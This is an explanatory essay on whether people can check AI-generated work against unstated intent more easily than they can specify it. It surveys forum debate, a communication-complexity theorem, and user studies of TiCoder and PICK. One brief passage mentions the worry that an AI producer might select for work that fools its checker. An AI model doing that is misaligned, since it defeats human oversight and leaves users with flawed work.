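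Shah allows that he and Christiano might be fooling themselves, and that their intuitions might really come from the belief that checking is easy, but he does not think his views depend on that belief. Another commenter denies that Christiano believes this, since Christiano thinks it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job.

Shah is right that the two claims differ, and a buyer's failure to notice a flaw does not refute the comparative one. But for a user with unstated intent, neither claim settles the choice between checking and specifying, because unnoticed flaws are a problem either way. Someone who does not realise that screen height affects their neck will not notice the problem in a finished desk or specify the right height beforehand.

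Wentworth is more pessimistic about specifying than about checking. He imagines paying a contractor to write part of an app and getting back a large amount of code. Some software can check code against a formal statement of what it should do. But he says that writing the statement would take at least as much work as writing the code, and that he often does not understand what he wants well enough to write it at all.

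If he is right, specifying the intent takes at least as much effort as producing the work. If Shah is also right that checking an attempt takes less effort than producing the work, then checking is easier than specifying, unless so few attempts are right that the user has to check a great many. This holds only for formal specifications. Writing a brief in plain English takes far less work than writing the code, though the brief leaves more to interpretation.

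### The refrigerator

In the comments on the second post, somebody asked whether Wentworth was thinking of problems outside NP. Wentworth replied that most real-world problems are outside it, and gave the example of shopping for a refrigerator. He wants to know which one is best for him according to his own long-term values. To put this question in the form NP requires, he would have to write a test that only the best refrigerator for him would pass. He has no idea how to write this test, and could not do it even if the test could use a perfect simulation of him, because his long-term values are not the same as what he says he wants or what he chooses.

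Wentworth then imagines that an AI system gives him what it claims is a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is best for him. He could not check this either. A machine can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the ones before, but the proof might assume that in ten years he will care more about quiet than about shelf space. Wentworth does not understand his own values well enough to tell whether such an assumption is right.

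This is a serious problem for the idea that producers should supply proofs with their work. A proof that a program halts needs no assumptions about the user. With the refrigerator, the user can reject any proof that is too hard to follow, but a short, clear proof can still rest on a false assumption about them.

A commenter replied that Wentworth was using "problem" in two senses. In complexity theory, a problem is a precisely stated mathematical question, and some of these questions are hard because answering them takes too much computing. Choosing a refrigerator is not hard for that reason. If Wentworth could write a function f that gave each refrigerator a score, and f was quick to compute, the problem would be in P as well as NP. With 200 refrigerators on sale, a computer could score them all and pick the highest. Because all the difficulty is in writing f, the commenter concluded that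 complexity classes have little to do with the question.

That is correct, but it does not weaken Wentworth's position, because even a more capable verifier would have nothing definite to check until somebody wrote f.

Wentworth's wording suggests that there is a right f to find, since he speaks of long-term values that differ from his statements and choices. Two other commenters disagreed about how well people know such values. One said that their own values seemed fairly simple and that AI systems could learn them from data. The other doubted this, because people are often unsure whether a big decision, such as changing jobs or moving to another country, was good even after making it.

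The second commenter also said the answer depends on the size of the question. They can review a colleague's finished code much faster than they could have written it. Judging whether it was the right feature to build requires knowing the whole project plan, and sometimes several months of watching how people use the feature. To be confident that the company was developing the right products, they would rather make the decision themselves. Users may therefore have a definite standard for the details of a piece of work but only a vague one for its purpose.

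### Three different obstacles

The examples in these threads support three claims, which participants sometimes conflate: that no criterion exists, that one exists but takes a lot of effort to apply, and that one exists but people miss the flaw.

Suppose a buyer has not decided whether they would rather have a bigger freezer or more shelf space, and nothing about them settles it. No criterion exists for this choice. A verifier can still approve one refrigerator and reject another, but neither verdict is right or wrong, and more rounds of checking will not change that. A verifier-based design therefore fails for this part of the work until the buyer decides, although a verifier can still check that the refrigerator fits the space in the kitchen. The design also fails if the buyer has a preference that no one, including the buyer, can discover.

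If the buyer cares about the electricity bill, however, a criterion exists but is slow to apply, because they would have to measure the refrigerator's consumption for months. Another of Wentworth's examples is similar. A hundred workers each make one part of a product, the product fails, and the worker who made the backup yellow connector wants to know whether they did their job properly. That question has a definite answer, but finding it would be a large and expensive project. Such difficulties raise V, perhaps so far that the user would do better to write a specification or do the work themselves, but the verdict is still meaningful for a user who is willing to carry out the check.

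The third obstacle, which is harder to see from the outside, is that a quick check can produce a false acceptance. A refrigerator that hums may seem silent in a noisy shop and then keep its owner awake at night. The check took five minutes, so V is low, but the buyer accepted a refrigerator that is too loud.

A small calculation shows how much harm this can do. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, and let m be the chance that the checker approves an attempt that is wrong. Suppose that the checker approves every attempt that is right. The share of approved work that is wrong is then

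(1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m).

With p = 0.5 and m = 0.1, the share of approved work that is bad is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. With p = 0.05 and the same m, it is 0.095/0.145, or about 66 percent. A checker that catches nine out of ten bad attempts will therefore approve mostly bad work if good work is rare enough. The process also looks more efficient than it is. At 5 minutes a check and p = 0.05, this checker takes about 34 minutes on average to approve something, compared with 100 minutes for a checker that makes no mistakes.

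Unnoticed flaws can therefore make a verifier-based design less reliable or defeat it, depending on m. If m is small and many attempts are right, the user will occasionally get a bad result. If the producer selects for work that fools the checker, as Wentworth fears, m rises towards 1, where approval carries no information. Christiano's proposal to have AI systems point out flaws is a way to keep m low.

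How small m has to be also depends on the stakes. Wentworth is mainly concerned with AI systems that could kill people if they lacked a single necessary property, and for those even one false acceptance might be too many. Someone who wants a refrigerator or a report can tolerate a much higher rate.

### The cost of confirming that nothing better exists

In *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices* (2006), the computer scientist Noam Nisan and the economist Ilya Segal prove a theorem about checking work against private preferences. They study how to divide a set of items among several people. Each person has a value for every possible bundle of items, and nobody else knows these values. A bundle can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. For example, a left shoe is worth little without the right one. A division is efficient if no other division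 has a higher total value.

To separate checking from searching, suppose that someone who knows all the values announces a division, along with any supporting message they like. Each person checks the announcement against their own values, and the division goes ahead only if everyone accepts it. The theorem is about how long the message has to be for people to accept an efficient division in every case and never accept an inefficient one.

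Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a lamp and a rug. Each wants one of the items, which is worth $100 to them, and has no use for the other. The table shows the total value of each way to give them one item apiece. Giving both items to the same person is always worth $100.

| Ana wants | Ben wants | Lamp to Ana, rug to Ben | Rug to Ana, lamp to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Lamp | $100 | $100 |
| Rug | Rug | $100 | $100 |
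| Lamp | Rug | $200 | $0 |
| Rug | Lamp | $0 | $200 |

Suppose the announcement is just "lamp to Ana, rug to Ben", whether they both want the lamp or both want the rug. The division is efficient in both cases, so Ana and Ben must each say yes whichever item they want. But then they will also both say yes when Ana wants the rug and Ben wants the lamp, and each will get the item they have no use for. Neither can spot the mistake, because each knows only their own preference.

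Adding prices to the announcement solves the problem. If both want the lamp, the announcement can be "lamp to Ana for $100, rug to Ben for nothing". Ana is content because the lamp is worth exactly $100 to her and the rug is worth nothing. Ben values them the same way, so he is content with the free rug. But if Ana wanted the rug instead, she would object to paying $100 for the lamp when the rug was free.

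Nisan and Segal prove that any message that does this job has to reveal such supporting prices. When values are unrestricted, two people may need a separate price for every bundle. L items make 2ᴸ − 1 bundles, so two items need 3 prices and twenty need 1,048,575. Limiting values to two, so that each bundle either satisfies a person or does not, hardly helps. The message can still need at least one bit for every bundle containing exactly half the items, which is 2 bits for two items, 6 for four and 184,756 for twenty.

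The difficulty of checking against private preferences carries over to AI-generated work. The theorem applies directly to work for several people with different tastes, but not to a single user choosing among known options, because someone who knew the user's values could name the best option and the user could just say yes. The theorem counts only what people have to tell one another, not the time they spend working out what they prefer.

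It does apply to a single user if the producer has private information too. Suppose the items are twenty optional features of an app. The user knows what each combination would be worth to them, and the producer knows what each would cost to build. Finding the combination with the greatest value after costs is mathematically the same problem as dividing items between two people. Even a user who is certain of their preferences might therefore need an impossibly long exchange to confirm that the proposed combination is best.

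This is the worst case, though. If the value and cost of each feature do not depend on the others, twenty separate comparisons are enough. Real preferences probably fall between these two extremes.

The requirement to find the best option does not carry over, because most users only want work that is acceptable. If Ana and Ben would be happy with any division worth at least $100, they can check one by each reporting the value of their own share and adding the two numbers. They can also easily show that a division is not the best if someone proposes a better one. They each report what the two divisions are worth to them, which takes four numbers in total. This agrees with Christiano's point that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. Ana and Ben need the long message only to confirm that no better division exists.

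This helps only if "acceptable" means a fixed standard rather than "nearly as good as the best". Two people dividing a set of items can always get at least half of the best possible total value by giving everything to whoever values the whole set more. Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing more than half also takes communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

Wentworth's question is the difficult kind because he asks for the best refrigerator. Finding one that fits the kitchen, keeps food cold and does not hum would be much easier. But Nisan and Segal also assume that everyone involved knows exactly what each bundle is worth to them, and Wentworth says he does not know this about refrigerators. Their theorem therefore supports the claim that a criterion can be very hard to apply, but it does not show whether the user has one.

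## The case that intent can be broken into small questions and tests

Wentworth could not write a function that scores refrigerators by his long-term values, but he could presumably say at once whether he would accept one that hums at night. A third position in the debate builds on small answers like this. Its supporters think that even if checking intent is not naturally easier than specifying it, developers can make it easier by having a machine propose tests or examples for the user to accept or reject. The answers add up to a specification that the user never had to write, so many small checks replace one large S.

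### Lahiri's programme

The fullest statement of this position is Lahiri's programme of intent formalization, the automatic translation of what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. Part of the motivation is that many people now accept generated code without reading it. They cannot catch a misreading in code they never look at, but they might catch it in a short test. Lahiri arranges specifications on a spectrum:

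- **Tests** give the right output for one particular input.
- **Code contracts** are conditions that a computer checks whenever the program runs, such as the postcondition for the duplicates problem.
- **Logical contracts** cover every possible input, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the code meets them.
- **Domain-specific languages** are specialised notations in which a specification can be complete enough for a computer to turn it directly into correct code.

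A user can start with a few tests of the parts of a request most likely to be ambiguous, and add more if mistakes would have serious consequences.

There is some evidence that language models can do the translating. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by models caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of bugs from large Java projects. The 3DGen system turned the standards documents for 20 network formats into provably correct programs for reading data in those formats. A committee had already written down how each format must work, but most users have no such document for their own preferences.

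Lahiri concedes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source of right answers. The programme therefore aims to get as much information as possible from each answer the user gives.

### Scoring a specification with right and wrong outputs

A specification can fail the user in two ways. It is unsound if it rejects acceptable work, and incomplete if it accepts unacceptable work. Nobody can test either property in full, because nobody has a list of everything the user would accept. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, estimates both from a set of tests, each of which pairs an input i with a right output o:

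- The specification is sound on the tests if it accepts o for input i in every pair.
- To measure completeness, a program changes each right output into several wrong ones. The score is the share of these that the specification rejects.

Neither measure requires any code that solves the problem, so a user could find a bad specification before the producer starts work.

One of Lahiri's examples is a request to find the elements that two lists share. GPT-4 wrote a specification for it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In plain English, it had two conditions:

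1. Every number in the result is in both lists.
2. No number appears in the result twice.

The researchers who built the dataset had reviewed this specification by hand and labelled it "strong", their highest grade. One test uses the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], for which the right output is [4, 5]. The table shows how the specification handles this output and four wrong ones.

| Output | Is it right? | Does the specification accept it? |
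|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | Yes | Yes |
| [6] | No | No, because 6 is not in the second list |
| [4] | No | Yes |
| [5] | No | Yes |
| [ ] | No | Yes |

The specification is sound on this test but incomplete, because it doesn't require the result to contain all the shared numbers. A program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list. Lahiri's tool gave the specification a completeness score of 0.6. Changing the first condition to "a number is in the result if and only if it is in both lists" fixes this by ruling out the last three outputs.

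Lahiri had managed to check 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications by the time the paper came out. With a few exceptions, those labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. The tool found at least two other specifications that were wrongly labelled strong. One was for a function that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. The specification required only that no difference be larger than the result, so a result of a billion would usually pass.

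Three more "strong" specifications failed the soundness check because the dataset's creators had made mistakes when copying the tests. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25. A failed check shows that a specification and a test conflict, but a person still has to work out which one is wrong.

The completeness score also depends on which wrong outputs Lahiri's tool tries. The tool altered lists by dropping a number or inserting a random one. The corrected specification for shared elements would reject every such change and earn a perfect score, but it would still accept [5, 4], which is wrong for a user who needs ascending order. Lahiri acknowledges that the altered outputs should resemble real mistakes made by people and AI systems.

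These measures work on a benchmark because somebody has already expressed the intent as tests. The tool used those tests to detect that GPT-4 had misread the duplicates problem. For a new request, the user has to provide the tests.

### How TiCoder chooses its questions

TiCoder is a system for getting those tests with little effort. Its first evaluation, in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), used simulated answers and left a study with real users for later. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, carried out that study. The system works as follows:

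1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and records which ones pass.
4. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
5. The user marks the test as right, wrong or undefined, which means that the function is not meant to handle that input. In one version, the user can also supply the right output.
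6. TiCoder discards the candidates that contradict the answer and returns to step 4, usually for a fixed number of rounds.
7. The user receives the remaining programs in ranked order, along with the tests they approved.

TiCoder looks for the test that splits the candidates most evenly. It scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger. If five of ten candidates pass a test and five fail, the score is 1, and the system can discard five whichever way the user answers. If nine pass and one fails, the score is 1/9, and the answer will probably remove only one. If all ten pass, the score is 0.

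Lahiri illustrates this with the shared-elements request. In the first test, [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3], and the user accepts it. In the second, [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user rejects it, and TiCoder discards every program that keeps the repeated 2. The user may not have thought about repeated numbers when writing the request, but could decide at a glance how to handle them once shown an example.

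### What programmers did with TiCoder

Fakhoury and colleagues first ran TiCoder with four language models on two sets of programming problems, using each problem's reference solution in place of a user to answer the system's questions. Within five questions, the chance that the system's first suggestion was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. Real users would probably gain less because, unlike the reference solution, they can answer incorrectly.

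They then ran a controlled study with 15 programmers. Each participant did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task had five candidate programs, four of them faulty. One assistant showed all five. Another first showed two tests for the participant to accept or reject, and the third showed two inputs and asked for the right outputs. Participants who answered correctly had three or four programs left. Participants then had to pick out the correct program or report that there was none.

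| | No questions | Accept or reject tests | Supply outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluation | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Cognitive load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The rise from 40 to 84 percent was statistically significant, and so was the drop in self-reported cognitive load with both kinds of question. The rise to 64 percent and the differences in time were not.

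Having fewer programs to choose from can hardly explain the whole improvement, because a random guess would be right 20 percent of the time with five programs and 33 percent with three. The tests probably also drew attention to cases that participants would otherwise have missed. On one task without questions, a participant picked a faulty program without running any of the code, and two others wrote their own tests, which did not expose the bug.

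The gap between the two kinds of question also bears on whether people recognise what they want more easily than they describe it. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that some users might also have accepted 3 if it had been the proposed answer. In another task, though, every participant rejected an incorrect proposed answer.

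The study had only 15 participants, and its tasks were short Python functions meant for entry-level programmers. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but the study's table lists only six as working in industry.

A more serious limitation for the question of intent is that the researchers supplied the task descriptions and encouraged participants to ask about anything unclear, in order to approximate a user who already knows what they want. The result therefore shows that small questions help people check code against an intent somebody has explained to them, but not that the questions help people work out or express their own intent.

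### Choosing between readings with PICK

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, a paper by Prasad, Austen and colleagues for the 2026 programming conference ECOOP, applies a similar idea to notations many users cannot read reliably. One is the regular expression, a pattern that defines which strings of characters count as, for example, valid dates. A language model can write one from a short description, but the result may be several lines of dense symbols.

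The PICK tool has a model produce formal readings of the user's description, usually about four. It then shows the user concrete examples in pairs, because research on learning suggests that people notice differences more easily when they see cases side by side. For a regular expression, the examples are strings, and the user accepts each one, rejects it or marks it "unsure".

TiCoder relies on a language model to come up with useful tests, but PICK can calculate them. Given two readings, it finds a string that one allows and the other does not. This works only in restricted notations where a computer can always decide whether two readings are equivalent. No procedure can do that for programs in general.

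PICK drops a reading once two of the user's answers contradict it. It also requires positive support, so it does not select a reading just because the user rejected all the others. Prasad and colleagues give a sample run with four readings, R1 to R4, of a request for a pattern that matches Unix file paths. The table shows how many answers have contradicted each reading so far.

| String shown | User's answer | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
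|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | Accept | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ../a/ | Accept | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| /a | Accept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| // | Reject | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The second string eliminates R3, the third eliminates R2, and the fourth eliminates R1. That leaves R4, which the user has chosen without reading any of the patterns.

The researchers tested PICK online, with 50 people in each group. A control group chose from a list of candidate readings without seeing any examples. The other two groups classified examples, one with the list visible and one with it hidden. The first four problems in the table involved regular expressions, and the last three involved access-control policies, which are rules about who may view or change what.

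| Problem | List only | PICK, list visible | PICK, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

PICK users were more accurate on every problem, although the differences for variable names and the technology policy were too small to rule out chance. Showing or hiding the list made no significant difference.

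The dates problem had no correct candidate, so the right response was to reject all four. In the control group, 32 of the 50 participants chose one anyway. The most popular choice, with 19 votes, accepts 31 April as a valid date and rejects 31 January. Even among the 13 people in the control group who said they often used regular expressions, nobody got both the dates problem and the a-and-b problem right.

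PICK also changed the kind of mistake people made. On the access-control problems, its users were two to four times as likely as the control group to wrongly reject every candidate. They then need another round, but the control group's typical mistake, accepting a policy that was only nearly right, might go unnoticed for a long time. The researchers had not planned this comparison and present it only as something to investigate further.

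The third study comes closest to comparing checking with specifying. It used linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time such as "whenever the red light is on, the blue light will be on then or later". In two earlier studies, people trained in this logic wrote formulas for three such statements and got 43 and 44 percent right. PICK users, who were not assumed to have this training, instead judged examples of lights turning on and off, and reached the right formula 56 percent of the time. PICK had a clear advantage on only one of the three statements when each was considered separately. The comparison also favours PICK because the researchers had put the correct formula among the candidates.

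Like the TiCoder study, these experiments gave participants a clearly worded description and a right answer chosen by the researchers. Prasad and colleagues left out vague requests because requests written to be vague might not have made sense to participants. That choice is understandable, but users would need the most help with vague requests.

### Why small questions can win

Suppose a request leaves four yes-or-no choices open, such as whether to sort the result. There are then 2⁴ = 16 possible readings. Assume that they are equally likely and that the user wants exactly one of them. If the producer shows finished work for one reading at a time, and the user says only yes or no, the right one may come anywhere from first to sixteenth. The average number of attempts is

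(1 + 2 + … + 16)/16 = 8.5.

The earlier formula, 1/p, would give 16, because it allows the producer to repeat a reading that the user has already rejected.

If each question divides the remaining readings in half, the first answer leaves eight, the second four, the third two and the fourth one, so the user answers only four questions. In general, n readings take (n + 1)/2 attempts on average but only log₂ n questions. Twenty open choices produce about a million readings, which would take more than 500,000 attempts on average but only 20 questions.

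In the earlier hypothetical example, checking an attempt took 5 minutes and writing a specification took 30. Checking 8.5 attempts would therefore take about 42 minutes. Asking four questions at a minute each and checking the finished work once would take 9 minutes, less than either checking the attempts or writing the specification.

The advantage shrinks if some readings are much more likely than others. If one reading has a 90 percent chance of being right and the other fifteen are equally likely, showing the most likely one first takes only 1.8 attempts on average. A user with ordinary tastes may do better to look at the work right away. The calculation also assumes that a user who rejects an attempt gives no reason, but someone who says "sort it, and leave out the repeats" settles two choices at once.

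Real users also need more questions than the halving formula suggests. In the temporal-logic study, the three statements had 3, 7 and 9 candidate formulas, and participants who reached the right one classified a median of 8, 16 and 14 examples. Perfect halving would take at most 2, 3 and 4 questions, and trying the candidates one at a time would take 2, 4 and 5 attempts on average. Participants using PICK made more judgements than either method would need, partly because the study required four supporting answers before PICK would select a formula.

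On lists this short, then, PICK's advantage comes from asking questions that people can answer more accurately, not from asking fewer questions. Halving the list starts to matter when there are many readings. If PICK kept needing about four times the ideal number of questions, it would need about 40 for a thousand readings, compared with 500 attempts.

### When the right reading is missing or the user answers wrongly

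Questions can only select from the readings the system has produced, and a method that looks for disagreement among candidates is worst at finding a mistake they all share. Suppose every candidate for the shared-elements request sorts its result, but the user wants the numbers in the order of the first list. Given [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 3], every candidate returns [1, 2, 3]. The user would reject that result immediately, but because all the candidates agree on it, the test scores 0 and TiCoder puts it at the bottom of its list of questions.

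PICK offers some protection. Even with one reading left, it can show examples this reading accepts and rejects, and users can add their own. Prasad and colleagues also suggest drawing candidates from several models, or changing existing candidates to reflect mistakes people are known to make. If the user rejects everything, they can reword the request, and PICK applies their earlier answers to the new candidates.

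The user's answers also have to be right. In TiCoder, a single wrong answer discards every correct program. A user who answers each question correctly 95 percent of the time has an 81 percent chance of getting four in a row right (0.95⁴), but only a 36 percent chance of getting twenty. Asking about each point three times and taking the majority answer would raise the chance for four points to about 97 percent, but would require twelve questions. In early trials of PICK, one contradictory answer was enough to eliminate a candidate reading, and many participants eliminated all of them. This became noticeably less common once PICK required two contradictory answers.

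Repetition helps only if the mistakes are independent slips. Someone who thinks the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6] is 3 will probably make the same mistake with [2, 3, 5]. Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that people can skip a question when they know they are uncertain.

Finally, the examples have to be small enough to judge. A date pattern can be complicated, but the strings that test it are only ten characters long. Prasad and colleagues did not apply PICK to database queries, partly because a query can return a huge table, or a total that the user can confirm only by going back through the data. Similarly, a user may have to read most of a long report to judge its emphasis. Lahiri also notes that finding points of disagreement takes a lot of computation for large programs, because the system has to generate many complete versions to compare.

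### The step that nobody can formalise

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) raises an objection that applies to every method in this section. The paper argues against program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that software is correct. A program is formal and what people require of it is informal, so someone has to move from one to the other, and "the transition itself must necessarily be informal." The paper opens with a related challenge from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how anyone could show that a precise definition is the same as the vague intuition it is supposed to match.

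No proof can show that a specification matches the user's intent, because a proof can only relate formal statements to each other, and intent is informal. Writing a second specification to check the first leaves the same problem, since somebody then has to confirm that the second one matches the intent.

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) express the same limit in modern notation in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*. They treat the user's intent as a set U of acceptable programs, and point out that no computer can test directly whether a program belongs to U. For example, someone who asks for a file at a certain location may also care who owns it and who can read it. A specification that omits these requirements accepts every program in U, but also some that are not in U.

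Their remedy is to have the user approve a formal statement written to resemble ordinary language. On 21 tasks in Ansible, a language for managing computer systems, their verifier confirmed 83 percent of the correct programs and identified 92 percent of the incorrect ones. But approval is still an informal step, and Prasad and colleagues doubt that people judge abstract statements carefully enough for their approval to mean much.

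Supporters of small questions can accept the objection and still defend the method, because an example can show that a specification is wrong even when it doesn't prove that one is right. A user who rejects [2, 2] as the shared elements of two lists rules out any specification that allows it, without having to define what they want. Accepting a result is weaker evidence. A user who accepts [2, 3] may want the numbers in ascending order or in the order of the first list, since both give the same result here.

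Enough accepted examples can still make a serious mismatch unlikely. Suppose a specification gives the wrong result for 5 percent of the inputs the user will meet in practice. Twenty inputs drawn at random from those would all miss the problem 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰), but sixty would miss it less than 5 percent of the time. This calculation assumes random inputs, whereas TiCoder and PICK choose inputs that separate the candidates. Their approach finds differences between candidates quickly, but the user's approval is then weak evidence of how often the chosen candidate will fail.

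De Millo and colleagues also argued that checking a program against a specification is worthwhile only if the two were derived independently. This concern applies to TiCoder, where the same language model writes the programs and the tests, so one misunderstanding can affect both. The user's answers are the only independent evidence, and they cover only the behavior the tests check.

*Letter to the Editor*, a reply to the 1979 paper, called the paper's observations excellent but rejected its conclusions about verification. It argued that the paper had contrasted a reasonable kind of engineering with a version of verification that only the most naive supporters of verification believed in. Lahiri's programme is more modest than that version, since a few tests where confusion is most likely can be useful without covering everything the user wants.

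The problem of scale is harder to answer. De Millo and colleagues mentioned that the French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates. If no general rule predicts these rates, a user would have to confirm them one by one, and well-chosen questions would save very little work. De Millo and colleagues also observed that the specifications of real systems can change daily or even hourly. PICK can reuse a user's earlier answers when the request changes, but only if the user would still give the same answers. People's standards can also change as they look at outputs, which is called criteria drift, and this can make their answers out of date before they finish the questions.

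## Whether an automated verifier knows more about the user than the producer does

Even when an answer to one of PICK's questions is out of date, it comes from the user, who holds the preferences at issue (θ). A model that checks work in the user's place has only the information the user or the developer gave it, which is often the same request the producer worked from.

### When both models see the same prompt

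Suppose an employee uploads a 40-page report on whether their company should move offices and types "Summarise this for my manager on one page." Say that 70 in 100 people who type this want a neutral digest, and the rest want a summary that argues for the move because they hope the manager will approve it. The producer writes a neutral digest.

A verifier that receives the request, the report and the summary can reject a summary that runs to two pages, gets the rent wrong or leaves out the main finding. But it receives the same input whether the employee wanted a digest or a pitch, so it is equally likely to approve the digest in both cases. Of the digests it approves, 70 percent will be what the employee wanted, the same share as before it checked. If the producer offers one summary of each kind, the verifier does best by always picking the digest, and it will still be wrong for 30 employees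 in 100.

In the notation used earlier, the work y depends on the request x and on chance, and the verdict v depends on x, y and chance. For a given x, neither of them depends on θ, so

P(θ | x, y, v) = P(θ | x).

Someone who knows the request therefore learns nothing more about the user's preferences from seeing the work and the verdict. Here x stands for everything that both models receive, including any rubric or attached file. More rounds of checking don't help, because each round only adds text that the models derived from x. The employee, however, can tell from a glance at the digest whether it is the summary they wanted. Their yes or no carries 0.88 bits of information about which summary they wanted, compared with zero for the verifier's.

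The same limit applies to a request with many unstated choices. In the earlier example with five such choices, the producer guessed all of them correctly 59 percent of the time. If nobody could guess better from the prompt, even a verifier that catches every execution error can't raise the share of suitable work above 59 percent.

*APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) proves an extreme version of this for a benchmark with simulated users. Each user has a trait, such as enthusiasm, that shows in how they write. A hidden random table determines whether enthusiastic users want persuasive answers or the opposite. A judge model scores how persuasive each answer is, and the score counts for or against the producer depending on what the user wants. Since both preferences are equally likely, a producer that ignores the user's history earns zero on average, however biased the judge is. Real requests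 are usually more informative about what the user wants, because most people who send a given request want similar things.

Even when the prompt leaves a choice open, a model judge will usually favor one option. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had 21 model judges compare pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 qualities such as clarity and level of detail, and estimated how much weight each judge gave to each quality. The weights varied substantially between judges, but each judge's weights were reproducible across different portions of the data. One judge might therefore reliably prefer the digest and another the pitch, and a developer could mistake that consistency for knowledge of the user.

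### How a verifier could get ahead of the producer

The argument concerns the most that anyone can learn from the prompt, but a producer may learn much less. Suppose training has biased it toward persuasion, so that it writes a pitch 60 percent of the time. What it writes then suits 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46 employees in 100. A verifier that better predicts what people usually mean by the request can send every pitch back, which raises the figure to 70.

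There is good evidence that models can use the same information better when they judge than when they produce. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. At some stages they recognised the right answer well above chance but could almost never supply it. However, the models had been trained on those facts, and a model's training data doesn't include what a particular employee wants from a particular summary.

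Adding more verifiers does not solve the problem either. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 verifiers on tasks with known answers, weighting them by accuracy beat a simple average by up to 11.2 percentage points. Their method for estimating those weights with few labelled answers assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent. But if 33 verifiers read the same request for a summary, they all lack the same fact about the employee, so they are likely to make the same mistake.

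A more promising reply is that the verifier may have other information, such as the user's history, past edits or files. If the employee's drafts folder contains an email that begins "I'm hoping you'll approve the move", a verifier that can read it has a strong reason to reject the digest. This gives the verifier an advantage as long as the producer can't read the folder. In most cases, though, the developer could give the producer the same access, and the summary would probably be right the first time. The earlier argument then applies again, with x including the folder. A developer may have reasons to keep the files from the producer, for example if the producer is an outside service that the user doesn't trust with their email. Otherwise, the case for a separate verifier again depends on whether it makes better use of the information both models have.

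The verifier may also ask the user, as TiCoder and PICK do. This gives it new information about θ, but the user has to spend time providing it. Benchmarks can hide this effort. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), an assistant talks with a simulated user, and a separate judge model assesses whether the assistant's output satisfies all of that user's hidden preferences. Somebody had to write those preferences down for the test, and a verifier in ordinary use has no such list.

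### What an imperfect verifier still buys

A verifier that tracks the user only loosely can still be useful, because it can sort through many attempts at little cost. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove a formula for how much it gains. Let G be the user's true valuation of an attempt and P the verifier's score. Assume that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is ρ. Then G splits into two parts:

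G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is the part of the user's valuation that has nothing to do with the score. The verifier picks the attempt with the highest P out of N. Because this choice depends only on the scores, the chosen attempt's Z is zero on average, which leaves

expected gain = ρ × (expected highest score among N).

The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With N = 10, a perfect verifier (ρ = 1) therefore gains that much over a random pick, and any other verifier gains ρ times as much.

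Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with the average rater's, and the average rater's correlate at 0.5 with this user's. If the judge's scores are related to the user's only through the average rater's, then ρ = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the gain is 0.4 × 1.54, or about 0.62 standard deviations. The chosen attempt is typically better than about 73 percent of attempts, compared with 94 percent for a perfect verifier. A judge that matched the average rater perfectly would raise the gain only to 0.77 standard deviations.

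Without the condition about the average, those two correlations are consistent with any ρ from −0.12 to 0.92. ρ would be near the top of that range if the judge departed from the average in the same ways as the user, which would require information about the user, and near the bottom if it departed in opposite ways.

Under the same assumptions, a user who judges without error gains 0.56 by choosing between two attempts and 0.85 by choosing among three. The user would do better with three attempts than the judge does with ten, though at 5 minutes each, the three would take 15 minutes of the user's time. The judge would need about 10,000 attempts to match a perfect verifier with ten. Reddy M and Karmakar also give a shortcut, N^(1/ρ²), which yields 1.8 million, but they warn that it greatly overstates the number needed at practical values of N.

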